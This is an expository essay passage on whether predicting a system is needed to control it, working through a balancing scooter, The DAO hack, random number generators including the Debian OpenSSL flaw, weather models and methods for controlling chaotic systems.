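The program cannot do better with the same information, because none of it reflects those bumps. The standard deviation is now about 4.2 degrees, and the lean is within 3 degrees only about half the time. With a delay of ten steps, the lowest achievable variance is about 123.

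Control therefore needs some prediction. The prediction has to cover the time it takes to notice and correct a result, and be accurate enough to keep the behaviour within the chosen range. For the scooter, this means roughly estimating the lean over a quarter of a second. Forecasting the lean a minute ahead would be impossible and isn't needed.

Chin and colleagues mention an accident in which a short-range prediction failed. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her as she crossed the road. Its driving system did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Even a rough prediction that she would enter the car's lane would have been reason enough to brake.

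### How much information control needs

Information theory can identify the minimum information an operator needs to control a system. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The data-rate theorem covers a controller that receives perfect measurements over a limited connection. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to sensors that lose information themselves. The paper proves that measurements must supply information at least as fast as the uncontrolled system expands, or the average squared size of the system's state will grow without limit. For a system that multiplies its state by λ at each step, with λ at least 1, the minimum is log₂ λ bits per step.

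The scooter has λ = 1.2, so the minimum is log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits per step, or roughly one yes-or-no answer every four steps. The bound also holds with noise. It is only a lower limit, and a scooter whose lean stays bounded might still lean much too far for the rider. The minimum depends on how fast errors grow, not on how many digits it would take to write down the exact lean.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. It concerns *entropy*, which is the amount of uncertainty about a system's state, again in bits. As *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains, it applies to a single correction:

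ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve if it observes the system first. ΔH_open is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system, and I(X; C) is the information it has gathered about the system's state.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the controller acts without reading the cell, the cell remains equally likely to contain either value, so ΔH_open is 0. If the controller reads the cell first, it gains one bit of information and can ensure that the cell ends up containing 0. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits. The cell then ends up containing 0 in 90% of cases, which reduces the entropy by the same 0.53 bits.

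If the controller has a third option, to write a 0 regardless of what was there before, it can now remove all the uncertainty without looking, so ΔH_open is 1 bit. Programmers do this whenever they reset a variable. They don't need to know the old value, only that the reset will work. Restricting the output works similarly, as with the program in the previous section that replaces every number above 100 with 100.

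A defender of argument A could answer that all of these cases involve some kind of prediction. The scooter's developer predicts that its lean will stay small, and the programmer predicts that the reset will produce a 0. If "predicting" includes rough and statistical prediction, the second premise becomes plausible again. But then the conclusion applies only to systems whose response to correction nobody can predict even roughly over the time a correction takes. To show that a particular program is out of control, a critic would have to show that it is such a system, and showing that nobody can guess its next output wouldn't be enough. The original argument A does hold when control requires one exact output, since nobody can make the scooter lean by exactly 0.4 degrees at the next step.

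### The DAO

People can also fail to control a system they can predict. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) notes that a machine may remain predictable while it follows the wrong path after a fault. For example, anyone watching a scooter whose steering has jammed to the left can predict that it will go in a circle.

The DAO was an investment fund that consisted of a program. It opened in spring 2016 on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs called smart contracts. Investors put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $150 million, and were supposed to vote on how to invest it. Anyone could read the code. Smart contracts have to be deterministic, because all the computers on the network must arrive at the same result, so anyone could also run a copy of The DAO and learn exactly how it would respond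 to a given request.

The developers had chosen every line of the program, but nobody can edit an Ethereum contract's code once it is running, and they had not included a switch to halt it. Moving the money to a corrected contract would have required a vote of the investors, which took too long for an emergency.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited the order of two instructions in an investment fund's program. When an investor left the fund, the program paid out the investor's share and only then set the recorded balance to zero. Each payout ran the attacker's own contract, which requested another withdrawal before the balance was reset, so the program paid the same share repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, left the fund while its authors watched.

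Being able to predict what The DAO would do did not enable its developers to stop the attack. They had not foreseen it, and nobody could predict which requests strangers would send. Once the withdrawals had started, though, any programmer could work out what the next request would do.

The case is a more direct problem for argument B. The programmers had as much control over the code as anyone could have, and the program did exactly what the code specified. But strangers supplied the inputs, and one of them used those inputs to control the program's behaviour. Even if the programmers had chosen the first thousand inputs themselves, the attacker could still have taken control with the next few.

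The people who ran the Ethereum network had corrective control, because they could reverse the withdrawals if enough of them agreed. The developers of The DAO could not have done so by themselves. The contract's rules kept the drained money in a separate account for about four weeks, and the network's operators used this time to agree on a change to the network's software. On 20 July most of them adopted the change, which moved the money to a new contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued with the unaltered record, under the name Ethereum Classic.

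Prediction and control can therefore occur in any combination. In the table, "predictable" means exactly predictable, and each example names who has or lacks control of the behaviour.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A sorting program that alternates between the left and the right pair. Its programmer can work out every line in advance and make sure that the list ends up sorted. | The DAO during the attack. Its authors could work out what each request would do but could not stop the withdrawals. |
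| Not predictable | The scooter with up-to-date measurements. The developer cannot predict the next lean but keeps it within 3 degrees at 99.7% of the steps. | The scooter with its motor off. The developer cannot predict which way it will fall and has no means of keeping it upright. |

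## Random number generators

People who reject argument A often point to random number generators. Games, simulations and encryption need numbers that nobody can guess, and few people would say the programs that supply them are out of control.

### A generator small enough to run by hand

*Random-Number Generators*, a set of teaching notes on simulation, includes a pseudorandom generator with the rule

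x(n+1) = (5 x(n) + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. If the seed is 7, the next number is the remainder of 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which is 6. The one after that is the remainder of 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which is 1. Counting the seed, the first eight numbers are 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. The next eight are 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13 and 4, and then the sequence returns to 7 and repeats. Generators of this type, called linear congruential generators, have long been common in simulation software, usually with a modulus of about two billion instead of 16.

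The owner of this small generator knows that it will never produce a number outside the range from 0 to 15. She also knows the frequencies, because each number appears exactly once per cycle. She doesn't have to run the program to find this out. Hull and Dobell proved in 1962 that a rule of the form x(n+1) = (a x(n) + c) mod m visits all m numbers exactly when

1. c and m have no common factor except 1,
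2. every prime that divides m also divides a − 1, and
3. if 4 divides m, then 4 also divides a − 1.

Here m is 16, c is 3 and a − 1 is 4, so all three conditions hold, whatever the seed. If she changed the multiplier from 5 to 3, the third condition would fail. Starting from 7, the sequence would be 7, 8, 11, 4, 15, 0, 3, 12 and then 7 again, so half of the numbers from 0 to 15 would never appear.

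Turing arranged for an early computer at Manchester to have an instruction that supplied truly random numbers. According to *A Brief History of Random Numbers*, programmers found it maddening, because a program that used it never ran the same way twice and was nearly impossible to test. A pseudorandom number generator produces the same sequence each time it is given the same seed, so a programmer can repeat the exact run in which an error occurred. An engineer can also test two designs for a supermarket checkout on the same simulated customers, so that any difference in the queues comes from the design.

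How well an outsider can predict the generator depends on what he can see. Suppose a game uses it to toss a coin, showing heads for numbers from 8 to 15 and tails for the rest. After one toss, a player cannot tell which of eight numbers produced it, so he cannot be sure of the next toss. But the next toss shows the same side in 10 of the 16 cases, so he would win 62.5% of the time by always betting on a repeat. If he knows the rule, any five tosses in a row reveal the generator's place in the cycle, and he can predict every toss from then on. Beeler, Gosper and Schroeppel (1972), in *HAKMEM*, a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the same weakness in a generator that a colleague favoured, where two consecutive outputs were enough to predict all later ones.

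### Knuth's exercise on Lovelace

Knuth begins the chapter on random numbers in *The Art of Computer Programming* with the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that anyone who tries to produce random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". In an exercise in the same chapter, Knuth asks readers to discuss Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine "with random number generators in mind".

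*TAOCP 3.6 Exercise 2* reproduces the exercise with a solution that is not Knuth's. The solution largely supports Lovelace's view. A generator can produce numbers that are new to its programmer, but the rule and the seed determine them all. If the seed comes from the clock, the numbers also depend on information from outside the program.

Contrary to the solution, a programmer can practically predict the millionth number without essentially repeating the machine's work. Applying the small generator's rule twice gives x(n+2) = (9 x(n) + 2) mod 16, a rule of the same form that jumps two places. Applying that rule twice gives x(n+4) = (x(n) + 4) mod 16, which jumps four. Each doubling takes one short calculation, so about 25 calculations are enough to jump a million places, even with a very large modulus.

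The exercise is also a good test of argument B, since the owner chooses the code, the parameters and the seed. If she wants the third number after the seed to be 12, she can count back three places in the cycle and start from 11. But the seed also determines every other number. There are 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences of three numbers, and her 16 seeds can produce only 16 of them. The sequence 4, 4, 4 is not one of these, so in control theory terms it is outside the reachable set unless she changes the rule.

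Someone who controls every setting can also produce a bad generator. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Nicholas Metropolis proposed a method that squares a four-digit number and takes the middle four digits of the result as the next number. The square of 7182 is 51,581,124, so the next number is 5811. In the teaching notes, this sequence reaches 0 at the fourteenth step and then produces only zeros.

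RANDU, a generator that was once in wide use, had a less obvious fault. Its rule was x(n+1) = 65,539 x(n) mod 2³¹, and its numbers were spread evenly over their range. But 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, from which it follows that

x(n+2) = (6 x(n+1) − 9 x(n)) mod 2³¹

When plotted as points in a cube, groups of three consecutive numbers from the generator all lie on 15 parallel planes. A simulation that used these groups to place particles in a box would leave most of the box empty, but checking how often each number occurs would not reveal the problem.

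### Generators for encryption

A generator that creates secret keys has to be unpredictable even to an attacker who knows its code and has seen its earlier output. Cryptographers define this with the *next-bit test*. Let b₁, b₂, … be the bits (zeros and ones) that the generator produces from a random seed of n bits, and let A be any program that tries to predict the next bit in a reasonable time. The generator passes if, for every such A and every position i,

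P[A(b₁, …, bᵢ) = bᵢ₊₁] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n)

where ε(n) is an advantage that becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The coin-tossing game fails, because a player can be right 62.5% of the time. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator which passes this test also passes every other statistical test that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time.

The Blum, Blum and Shub generator is designed to make its output hard to predict. It multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get m, repeatedly squares a number mod m, and outputs 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. With p = 7, q = 11 and a starting value of 3, the squares mod 77 are 9, 4, 16 and 25, then 9 again, so the output repeats 1, 0, 0, 1. With large primes, the cycle is normally far too long to observe. According to the teaching notes, detecting any pattern in the bits is then as hard as finding p and q from m. The notes suggest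 primes of about 40 digits, but computers can now easily factor the product of two such primes, so a secure version needs primes of several hundred digits. The guarantee also assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved.

Even the owner of a good cryptographic generator has little power to choose its output. Suppose the generator uses a *hash function*, a calculation that is easy to carry out but that nobody knows how to reverse, and she wants the first 128 bits to be zeros. She can enter any seed, but the only way to find one that works is to keep trying, which should take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Argument B fails for this goal, although she knows the code and can replay any run. This rarely matters, because she rarely has a reason to want particular bits.

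### Hardware noise and health tests

The seed has to come from a source an attacker cannot observe. Computers usually get it from physical noise, such as small irregularities in the timing of an electronic oscillator. *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), belongs to a series of three standards for random bit generators. The other two cover deterministic generators and sources of noise, and this one covers how to combine them.

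Hardware can break, so the standards require a noise source to include *health tests* that run continuously. The *repetition count test* detects a source that is stuck on one value. In a healthy source that produces zeros and ones with equal probability, the chance that the next 20 bits all match the current one is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A designer could therefore set the test to raise an alarm after 21 identical bits in a row. But at a million bits per second, a healthy source would set off this alarm every two seconds on average, so a fast source needs a higher limit.

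The *adaptive proportion test* detects a value that has become too common. A healthy source should produce about 512 ones in 1,024 bits, with a standard deviation of 16, so a count of 590 would be strong evidence of a fault. In an example from NIST, an oscillator synchronizes with the computer's clock and the output becomes constant. The repetition count test detects the repeated values and the generator shuts down, so its designers have corrective control without predicting any bits.

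The tests can miss other faults. Hill (2024) argues in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that the standard's procedure for setting the limits gives both tests little power to detect real failures in most designs, though the standard allows designers to choose better limits. The coin-tossing game would pass both tests because it never shows the same side more than four times in a row and heads come up exactly half the time, but five tosses are enough to predict the rest. The tests can detect some broken sources but cannot show that a source is unpredictable.

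### The Debian error

In September 2006, a change to Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, made the cryptographic random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL predictable. OpenSSL is a software library that many servers use for encryption. Tools that check programs for mistakes had warned that OpenSSL was reading memory before any data had been written to it. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* explains that Debian removed the lines of code that caused the warnings, but those lines also mixed random data into the seed.

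After the change, the generator still used the amount of random data it received, but ignored the data itself. Almost the only thing that varied was the process ID, a number below 32,768 that the operating system gives to each running program. Debian counted 32,767 possible sequences for each of three types of processor, or 98,301 in all. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) also allowed for three possible conditions of a file that affected the generator, and counted 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could compute all these key pairs in hours or days. If a server's public key was among them, the attacker had the matching private key and could impersonate the server.

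The numbers from any one machine still looked random, so the machine's owner had no reason for suspicion. Luciano Bello discovered the fault, and Debian disclosed it on 13 May 2008 in an advisory by Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Installing the corrected software didn't repair keys that people had already made. Yilek and colleagues surveyed about 50,000 servers and found 751 with weak keys, 30% of which still had them almost six months later. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) scanned 355,055 keys that mail servers used to sign email and found that 855 still came from the faulty generator.

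With random number generators, people lost control because the output was predictable. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in earlier versions of the NIST standard, could be predictable to anyone who knew a secret about its constants. According to the encyclopedia article *NIST SP 800-90A*, later reports held that the generator probably contained such a backdoor, inserted by the US National Security Agency.

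### Random steps with a reliable result

Programmers also use random numbers in calculations whose result is not supposed to be random. Quicksort, a sorting method that the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1961, has a version that works as follows on a list of different numbers:

1. Pick one number at random as the *pivot*.
2. Compare every other number with the pivot, and put smaller ones to its left and larger ones to its right.
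3. Repeat this on each side until no group has more than one number.

Quicksort, like the earlier program that swapped neighbouring numbers at random, has a predictable result even though its steps are unpredictable. After step 2 the pivot is in its final position, and no later step moves it, so the list ends up sorted whichever pivots are picked.

The amount of work is also predictable on average. Take the numbers that will end up in positions i and j, with i before j. The program compares them only if it picks one of them as a pivot before any number that belongs between them, which has a probability of 2/(j − i + 1). Adding this up for all pairs in a list of n numbers gives an expected total of

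2(n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) − 4n

comparisons. For 1,000 numbers this is about 10,986. The worst possible series of picks needs 499,500, but its probability is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

If the program always used the first number as its pivot, a list that was already in order would need all 499,500 comparisons. Anyone who could submit lists could then deliberately slow the program down, much as the attacker on The DAO chose inputs to exploit it. Random pivots prevent this, as long as the person submitting the lists cannot predict them.

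The *Miller-Rabin test* checks whether a large number is prime, and here chance can affect the answer. To test an odd number n greater than 3, the program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d with d odd, and then does the following:

1. It picks a random whole number a from 2 to n − 2.
2. It calculates aᵈ mod n. If the result is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
3. Otherwise it squares the result mod n, up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 appears, n passes. If not, n is certainly not prime.

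A prime always passes. Other numbers pass only if the program picks a misleading value of *a*. For 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 is 2 × 45. If *a* is 10, then 10⁴⁵ mod 91 is 90, and 91 passes. If *a* is 2, the result is 57, which proves that 91 is not prime. Only 16 of the 88 possible choices of *a* are misleading.

Michael Rabin proved that for any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the possible values of a make it pass a round. Its chance of passing k independent rounds is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten rounds. This bound holds even if an attacker chose the number, provided the attacker couldn't predict the program's choices of a. A program that always used a = 2 would accept 2,047 as prime every time, although it equals 23 × 89.

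### Why the owner can do without exact prediction

Like the scooter, random number generators are a counterexample to argument A, but the owner of the small generator doesn't need feedback. Arithmetic keeps its output between 0 and 15 whether or not anyone monitors it. This counts as control of the behaviour because any number in that range is acceptable to her. If each number determined which of 16 valves opened, and valve 13 flooded the building, she would have a flood once every 16 draws on average. She could prevent it by making the program skip 13, but only if she knew what valve 13 did.

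A programmer who uses a random number generator has to know how often it produces each number and, as RANDU showed, particular sequences of numbers. Randomized quicksort and the Miller-Rabin primality test also depend on random choices with known probabilities, quicksort for its speed and Miller-Rabin for its accuracy.

Finally, she needs a specification that defines a fault. The next-bit test provides one for cryptographic generators, and once Bello had found the Debian error, it was clear that the generator was not working as intended. Sorting also has a clear specification, and a program can confirm that 1,000 numbers are in order by making 999 comparisons. The analogy with random number generators is weaker for software without such a specification, such as a chatbot that uses pseudorandom numbers to choose its words. It is also weaker for a program that pursues a goal because, as the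 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has stressed, its unexpected behavior is not like random noise.

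## Weather models

Weather models are the other common example in replies to argument A. They differ from random number generators because a forecast has to match something outside the program. A person might control, or fail to control, the model's code, a particular run, or the weather itself.

Meteorologists have full control of the code. They choose the equations and the size of the boxes into which the model divides the atmosphere. They also control each run, which starts from numbers that describe the present atmosphere. A forecaster who wanted the model to show sunshine on Saturday could keep altering those numbers slightly until a run did so. She has no reason to, because this would not change Saturday's weather. Argument B may hold for the forecast, but nobody chooses the atmosphere's equations or its present state.

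### Lorenz's two findings

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a simulated weather run. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. The program was deterministic, and Lorenz had chosen all its settings.

He published a much simpler example in 1963, a model of a fluid heated from below whose state consists of three numbers:

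dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x describes how fast and in which direction the fluid circulates, and y and z describe temperature differences. A plot of the state over time looks like the two wings of a butterfly. The state circles in one wing, crosses to the other after an irregular number of turns, and never repeats itself. Two runs that start in almost the same state are soon in different wings. This is *chaos*, the behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until exact prediction fails.

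The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had described the effect in a 1908 essay, which Math Tourist (2013) quotes. In *Birds and Frogs*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled hearing about another case in 1943. Amplifiers in early radar sets were behaving erratically, and the Air Force blamed the manufacturers. The mathematician Mary Cartwright showed that the amplifiers were obeying their equation, which had chaotic solutions. The manufacturers had built the amplifiers as intended but still did not get the behaviour they wanted.

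In 1969, Lorenz made the stronger proposal that some systems have a finite limit of prediction, which no reduction of the initial error can extend. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) argues that popular accounts confuse this claim with his earlier one. In the 1963 model, measuring the initial state more accurately always extends the forecast. If errors double every three days, halving the initial error adds three days, and ten halvings add a month. The atmosphere may have a finite limit because it contains motions of many sizes, and errors in the smaller ones grow faster. An error in the position of a low-pressure system doubles about every three days, an error in a single cloud doubles sooner, and an error in the turbulence below the cloud doubles sooner still.

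Palmer illustrates this with a model that forecasts low-pressure systems accurately for seven days. Suppose the observations are perfect, so that the only errors come from treating the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes removes the errors at the old scale, but those at the new scale grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. Even with infinitely many halvings, the total is

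7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

The figures are illustrative, though Palmer also estimates that day-to-day weather is predictable for about two weeks on average. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid motion have this property. If they do, the atmosphere is harder to predict than a pseudorandom generator with a known seed, because even almost perfect knowledge of today's atmosphere would be useless for forecasting the weather a month ahead.

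### Ensemble forecasts

Since exact prediction fails, forecasters also make statistical predictions. They run an *ensemble*, typically 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in a town on Saturday in 15 of the 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 30%. The ensemble also indicates how predictable the weather is at the moment, because the runs diverge faster when it is less predictable.

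Most weather models now use random numbers. A model cannot calculate processes smaller than its grid boxes, such as cloud formation, so it estimates their effects with formulas. Palmer argues that no deterministic formula can do this consistently, because the small motions have more than one possible effect on the large ones. Developers first added a random element to these formulas in a forecasting model in 1999, making individual runs less predictable in order to get the statistics right.

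A single day cannot prove a 30% forecast wrong, so forecasters check many days together. They collect all the days when the model gave a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 30% of them, and the other percentages match too, the probabilities are *reliable*. Forecasters also check the spread of the runs. When they sort the 50 forecast temperatures for a day, there are 51 places where the real temperature could fall, including below the lowest and above the highest. It should fall in each place equally often, so it should be outside the whole ensemble on about 2 days in 51. If this happens on 10 days in 51, the runs are too similar and the forecasts are overconfident.

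Reliable forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly reliable and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Suppose an ensemble says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and both figures are reliable. Its average score is

1/2 × 0.09 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.17

This is 19% lower than 0.21, and forecasters call that improvement the *skill* of the forecast.

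Good probabilities let people act to reduce the damage from events they can't control or predict with certainty. According to Palmer, relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending supplies. Many now set a threshold in advance and act when the ensemble's probability of a disaster exceeds it. If sending supplies early costs $100,000 and saves $500,000 when a flood comes, the agency should send them whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%.

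Machine-learned models have improved since Palmer described their forecast skill as comparable to that of physics-based models. A neural network learns from decades of past atmospheric states how one state leads to the next, instead of solving equations. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces ensembles in this way. When its developers tested it on the weather of 2019, it beat the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre began daily use of its own machine-learned model in February 2025 and added a machine-learned ensemble in July 2025, running both alongside its physics-based models. It reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. These networks still depend on physics-based models, which turn scattered observations into the complete atmospheric states that the networks need for training and as a starting point.

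A network can forecast well without having learned how small errors grow. Tobias Selz and George Craig, whose experiment Palmer describes, started pairs of forecasts from slightly different states and measured how fast they separated. When they made the initial differences 1,000 times smaller, the small-scale differences grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu, a machine-learned model. Palmer attributes this to the training data, in which small-scale errors are already about as large as they can get, so the network has no examples of their growth to learn from. The test covered only one network, from 2023, but it is a reason for caution about using such models to find small interventions with large effects.

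### Von Neumann's plan

Computer forecasting began partly as a plan to control the weather. The television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin set out the idea in *Outline of Weather Proposal October 1945*. *All Our Yesterdays* (2026) recounts that he and the mathematician John von Neumann presented it to the US Weather Bureau on 9 January 1946, at a meeting that was supposed to be secret. The New York Times reported it two days later.

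Dyson heard von Neumann lecture on the project in about 1950. In Dyson's account, von Neumann expected computers to divide the atmosphere into stable regions, which people could predict, and unstable regions, which they could control. Aircraft with smoke generators would warm or cool the air where a small push had the greatest effect, to stop a hurricane before it formed. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* identifies the line "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" as Dyson's paraphrase, though it is often quoted as von Neumann's own words.

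Von Neumann expected routine weather control in the 1960s. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes two attempts to control hurricanes. In 1947 an American team dropped 80 kg of dry ice on a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia. There is evidence that it had begun to turn before the drop, but nobody could rerun the day without the dry ice to check whether it had made a difference, as one can with a model. A later programme, Project Stormfury, started in 1962 and continued for decades without success.

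Dyson thought von Neumann failed because he did not know about chaos. A small push to a chaotic system usually moves it to another path that is just as unpredictable, so the person pushing cannot predict the result. This is a good objection to a single push, but someone who can observe the result and push again is in a much better position.

### Holding a chaotic equation steady

The *logistic map*, a simple model of an animal population, shows why. Let x(n) be the population in year n as a fraction of the largest possible one, and let r be a growth rate. Then

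x(n+1) = r x(n) (1 − x(n))

With r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.975, 0.095, 0.335, 0.869, 0.443 and so on without settling. It has a *fixed point*, a value that reproduces itself, at x = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.7436. But the population never stays there by itself, because any deviation is multiplied by about −1.9 at each step. A deviation of one millionth grows to about 0.1 in 18 steps.

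Suppose a manager can adjust r slightly each year, for example by changing the food supply. If the population deviates from the fixed point by d and she changes r by c, the next deviation is approximately

−1.9 d + 0.19066 c

where 0.19066 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point. This is zero if c ≈ 9.97 d. A deviation of at most 0.01 therefore requires a change in r of at most about 0.1.

For example, when x is 0.75, the deviation is about 0.0064. If she does nothing, the next value is 0.7313, which is on the other side of the fixed point and almost twice as far away. If she raises r by 0.0639 for that step, the next value is 0.7432, and the deviation shrinks to about −0.0004. One more correction reduces it to about a millionth, and the corrections soon become tiny too.

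If the population is far from the fixed point, she waits. The chaotic motion will eventually bring it within 0.01 of the fixed point, typically after dozens of steps, and then she can start correcting. If she can change r by only 0.05, she has to wait for the population to come within 0.005, which takes about twice as long on average.

She needs to predict only one step ahead, and only near the fixed point. Once she has the population under control, anyone can predict it a thousand years ahead as long as she keeps controlling it, which nobody could do before. Under Argument A, a person must be able to predict a system before she can control it, but here controlling the population is what makes long-range prediction possible.

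*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) introduced this method in a more general form. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating motions. The operator picks the one she prefers and makes small changes to a parameter to keep the system on it. She doesn't have to know the system's equations, because she can use past measurements to estimate where the motion lies and how deviations from it grow.

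Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage. At r = 2.8, the logistic map isn't chaotic, and the population it models settles at 0.643. Holding r anywhere between 2.7 and 2.9 only moves this resting value between 0.630 and 0.655. At r = 3.9, where the map is chaotic, changes to r of the same size can hold the population at 0.744 or make it alternate between 0.359 and 0.897, and the manager can switch between the two without redesigning anything.

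Ott and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable chaotic map and found, as their theory predicted, that the average wait for control to begin grows as the permitted changes get smaller. When they added noise, the system mostly stayed near the chosen motion, but an occasional large disturbance pushed it away, and it wandered chaotically until it came close enough to be controlled again. In the logistic map, the manager can correct for random disturbances of up to 0.009 per step.

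Physicists controlled a real chaotic device with the method later in 1990 and switched it at will between two repeating motions. Some devices change too fast for the controller to measure their state and work out a correction in time. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis solved this problem by computing the correction one or more cycles ahead (*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, 1994). The scooter's program handled delayed measurements in much the same way.

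### Nudging simulated weather

Researchers have since used small nudges to steer Lorenz's 1963 system. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed a fairer test, the *control simulation experiment*, in which one simulation stands in for nature. The controller has no access to that simulation's exact state or future and must rely on imperfect observations. It uses them to run an ensemble of forecasts, then uses the differences between the forecasts to find a small nudge that should improve the outcome.

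*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports an experiment of this type in which the controller kept the simulated nature in one wing of the butterfly. When it planned 300 time steps ahead, it needed smaller nudges than Miyoshi and Sun's method did over the same period. Shorter planning periods required larger nudges, because chaos had less time to amplify them. Chaos also amplifies forecast errors, so this approach requires a forecast that stays accurate over the planning period.

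A controller can keep a chaotic system within a desired range without making it predictable. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) uses Lorenz's equations with one parameter set to 20 instead of 28, at which the chaos is temporary and the state eventually falls into one of two permanent patterns. The controller was meant to prevent this. Each time z reached a peak, a random disturbance of up to 0.080 shifted it, and the controller could respond with a correction of at most 0.055. This was enough to keep the chaos going, even though the largest allowed correction was smaller than the largest disturbance. The controller moved the state to a nearby safe value instead of trying to cancel each disturbance. It chose that value so that another correction of at most 0.055 would be enough after the next disturbance. The peaks remained irregular but stayed in the range the experimenters wanted.

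Other experiments are closer to real weather. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) uses Lorenz's 1984 model, in which eddies interact with a jet stream. The paper adds seasons and random noise, and recalculates the nudge at every time step to limit the energy of the eddies or to avoid a dangerous type of circulation. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) is the first to apply the ensemble method from the one-wing experiment to a simulated tropical cyclone. It also criticizes many earlier storm-control simulations for treating an uncontrolled run as the truth beyond the point where a forecaster could predict what the storm would do without intervention.

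A controller in a simulation can change any variable by any permitted amount, but nobody has a practical way to push the real atmosphere precisely. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem by recommending that the controller choose its target only from futures that the available interventions can reach. The target should differ from the natural weather only in a small region, such as the area around a storm. The paper also argues that nobody can hold the weather to one path chosen in advance, so the controller has to keep switching to new targets. The controller's realistic aim is to stop errors from growing for a limited time.

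### The pinball dispute

Pinball became the test case in a dispute about whether chaos limits what even an extremely intelligent being could do. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing between three round disks with a radius R of 2 cm, at least L = 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance b. Because the disk is curved, the ball leaves at an angle that is off by at least 2b/R, and by the time it reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least

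2L/R × b = 5b

After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has grown to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. No intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond the twelfth bounce. Heninger concludes that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, since good players can keep a ball in play almost indefinitely. They catch it with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Heninger had also described this strategy, as evidence that players must avoid chaos, but Gwern saw it as proof that chaos doesn't limit their scores. He added that a fast controller can manage with poor predictions, as in experimental fusion reactors, where quick corrections contain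 a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds.

Heninger's calculation is correct for a player whose only input is the launch. Suppose instead that she could nudge the ball between bounces so that it headed to within 1 mm of the intended point on the next disk. Each bounce would increase the error to about 5 mm, and her next nudge would reduce it to 1 mm again. She could continue indefinitely with millimetre accuracy, while a player who controls only the launch, even with atomic accuracy, can't predict the ball's path after 12 bounces, although both games are equally chaotic. A real player has no flippers between the disks, so Heninger is right that she should keep the ball away from the disks, but his general conclusion about strategy is wrong.

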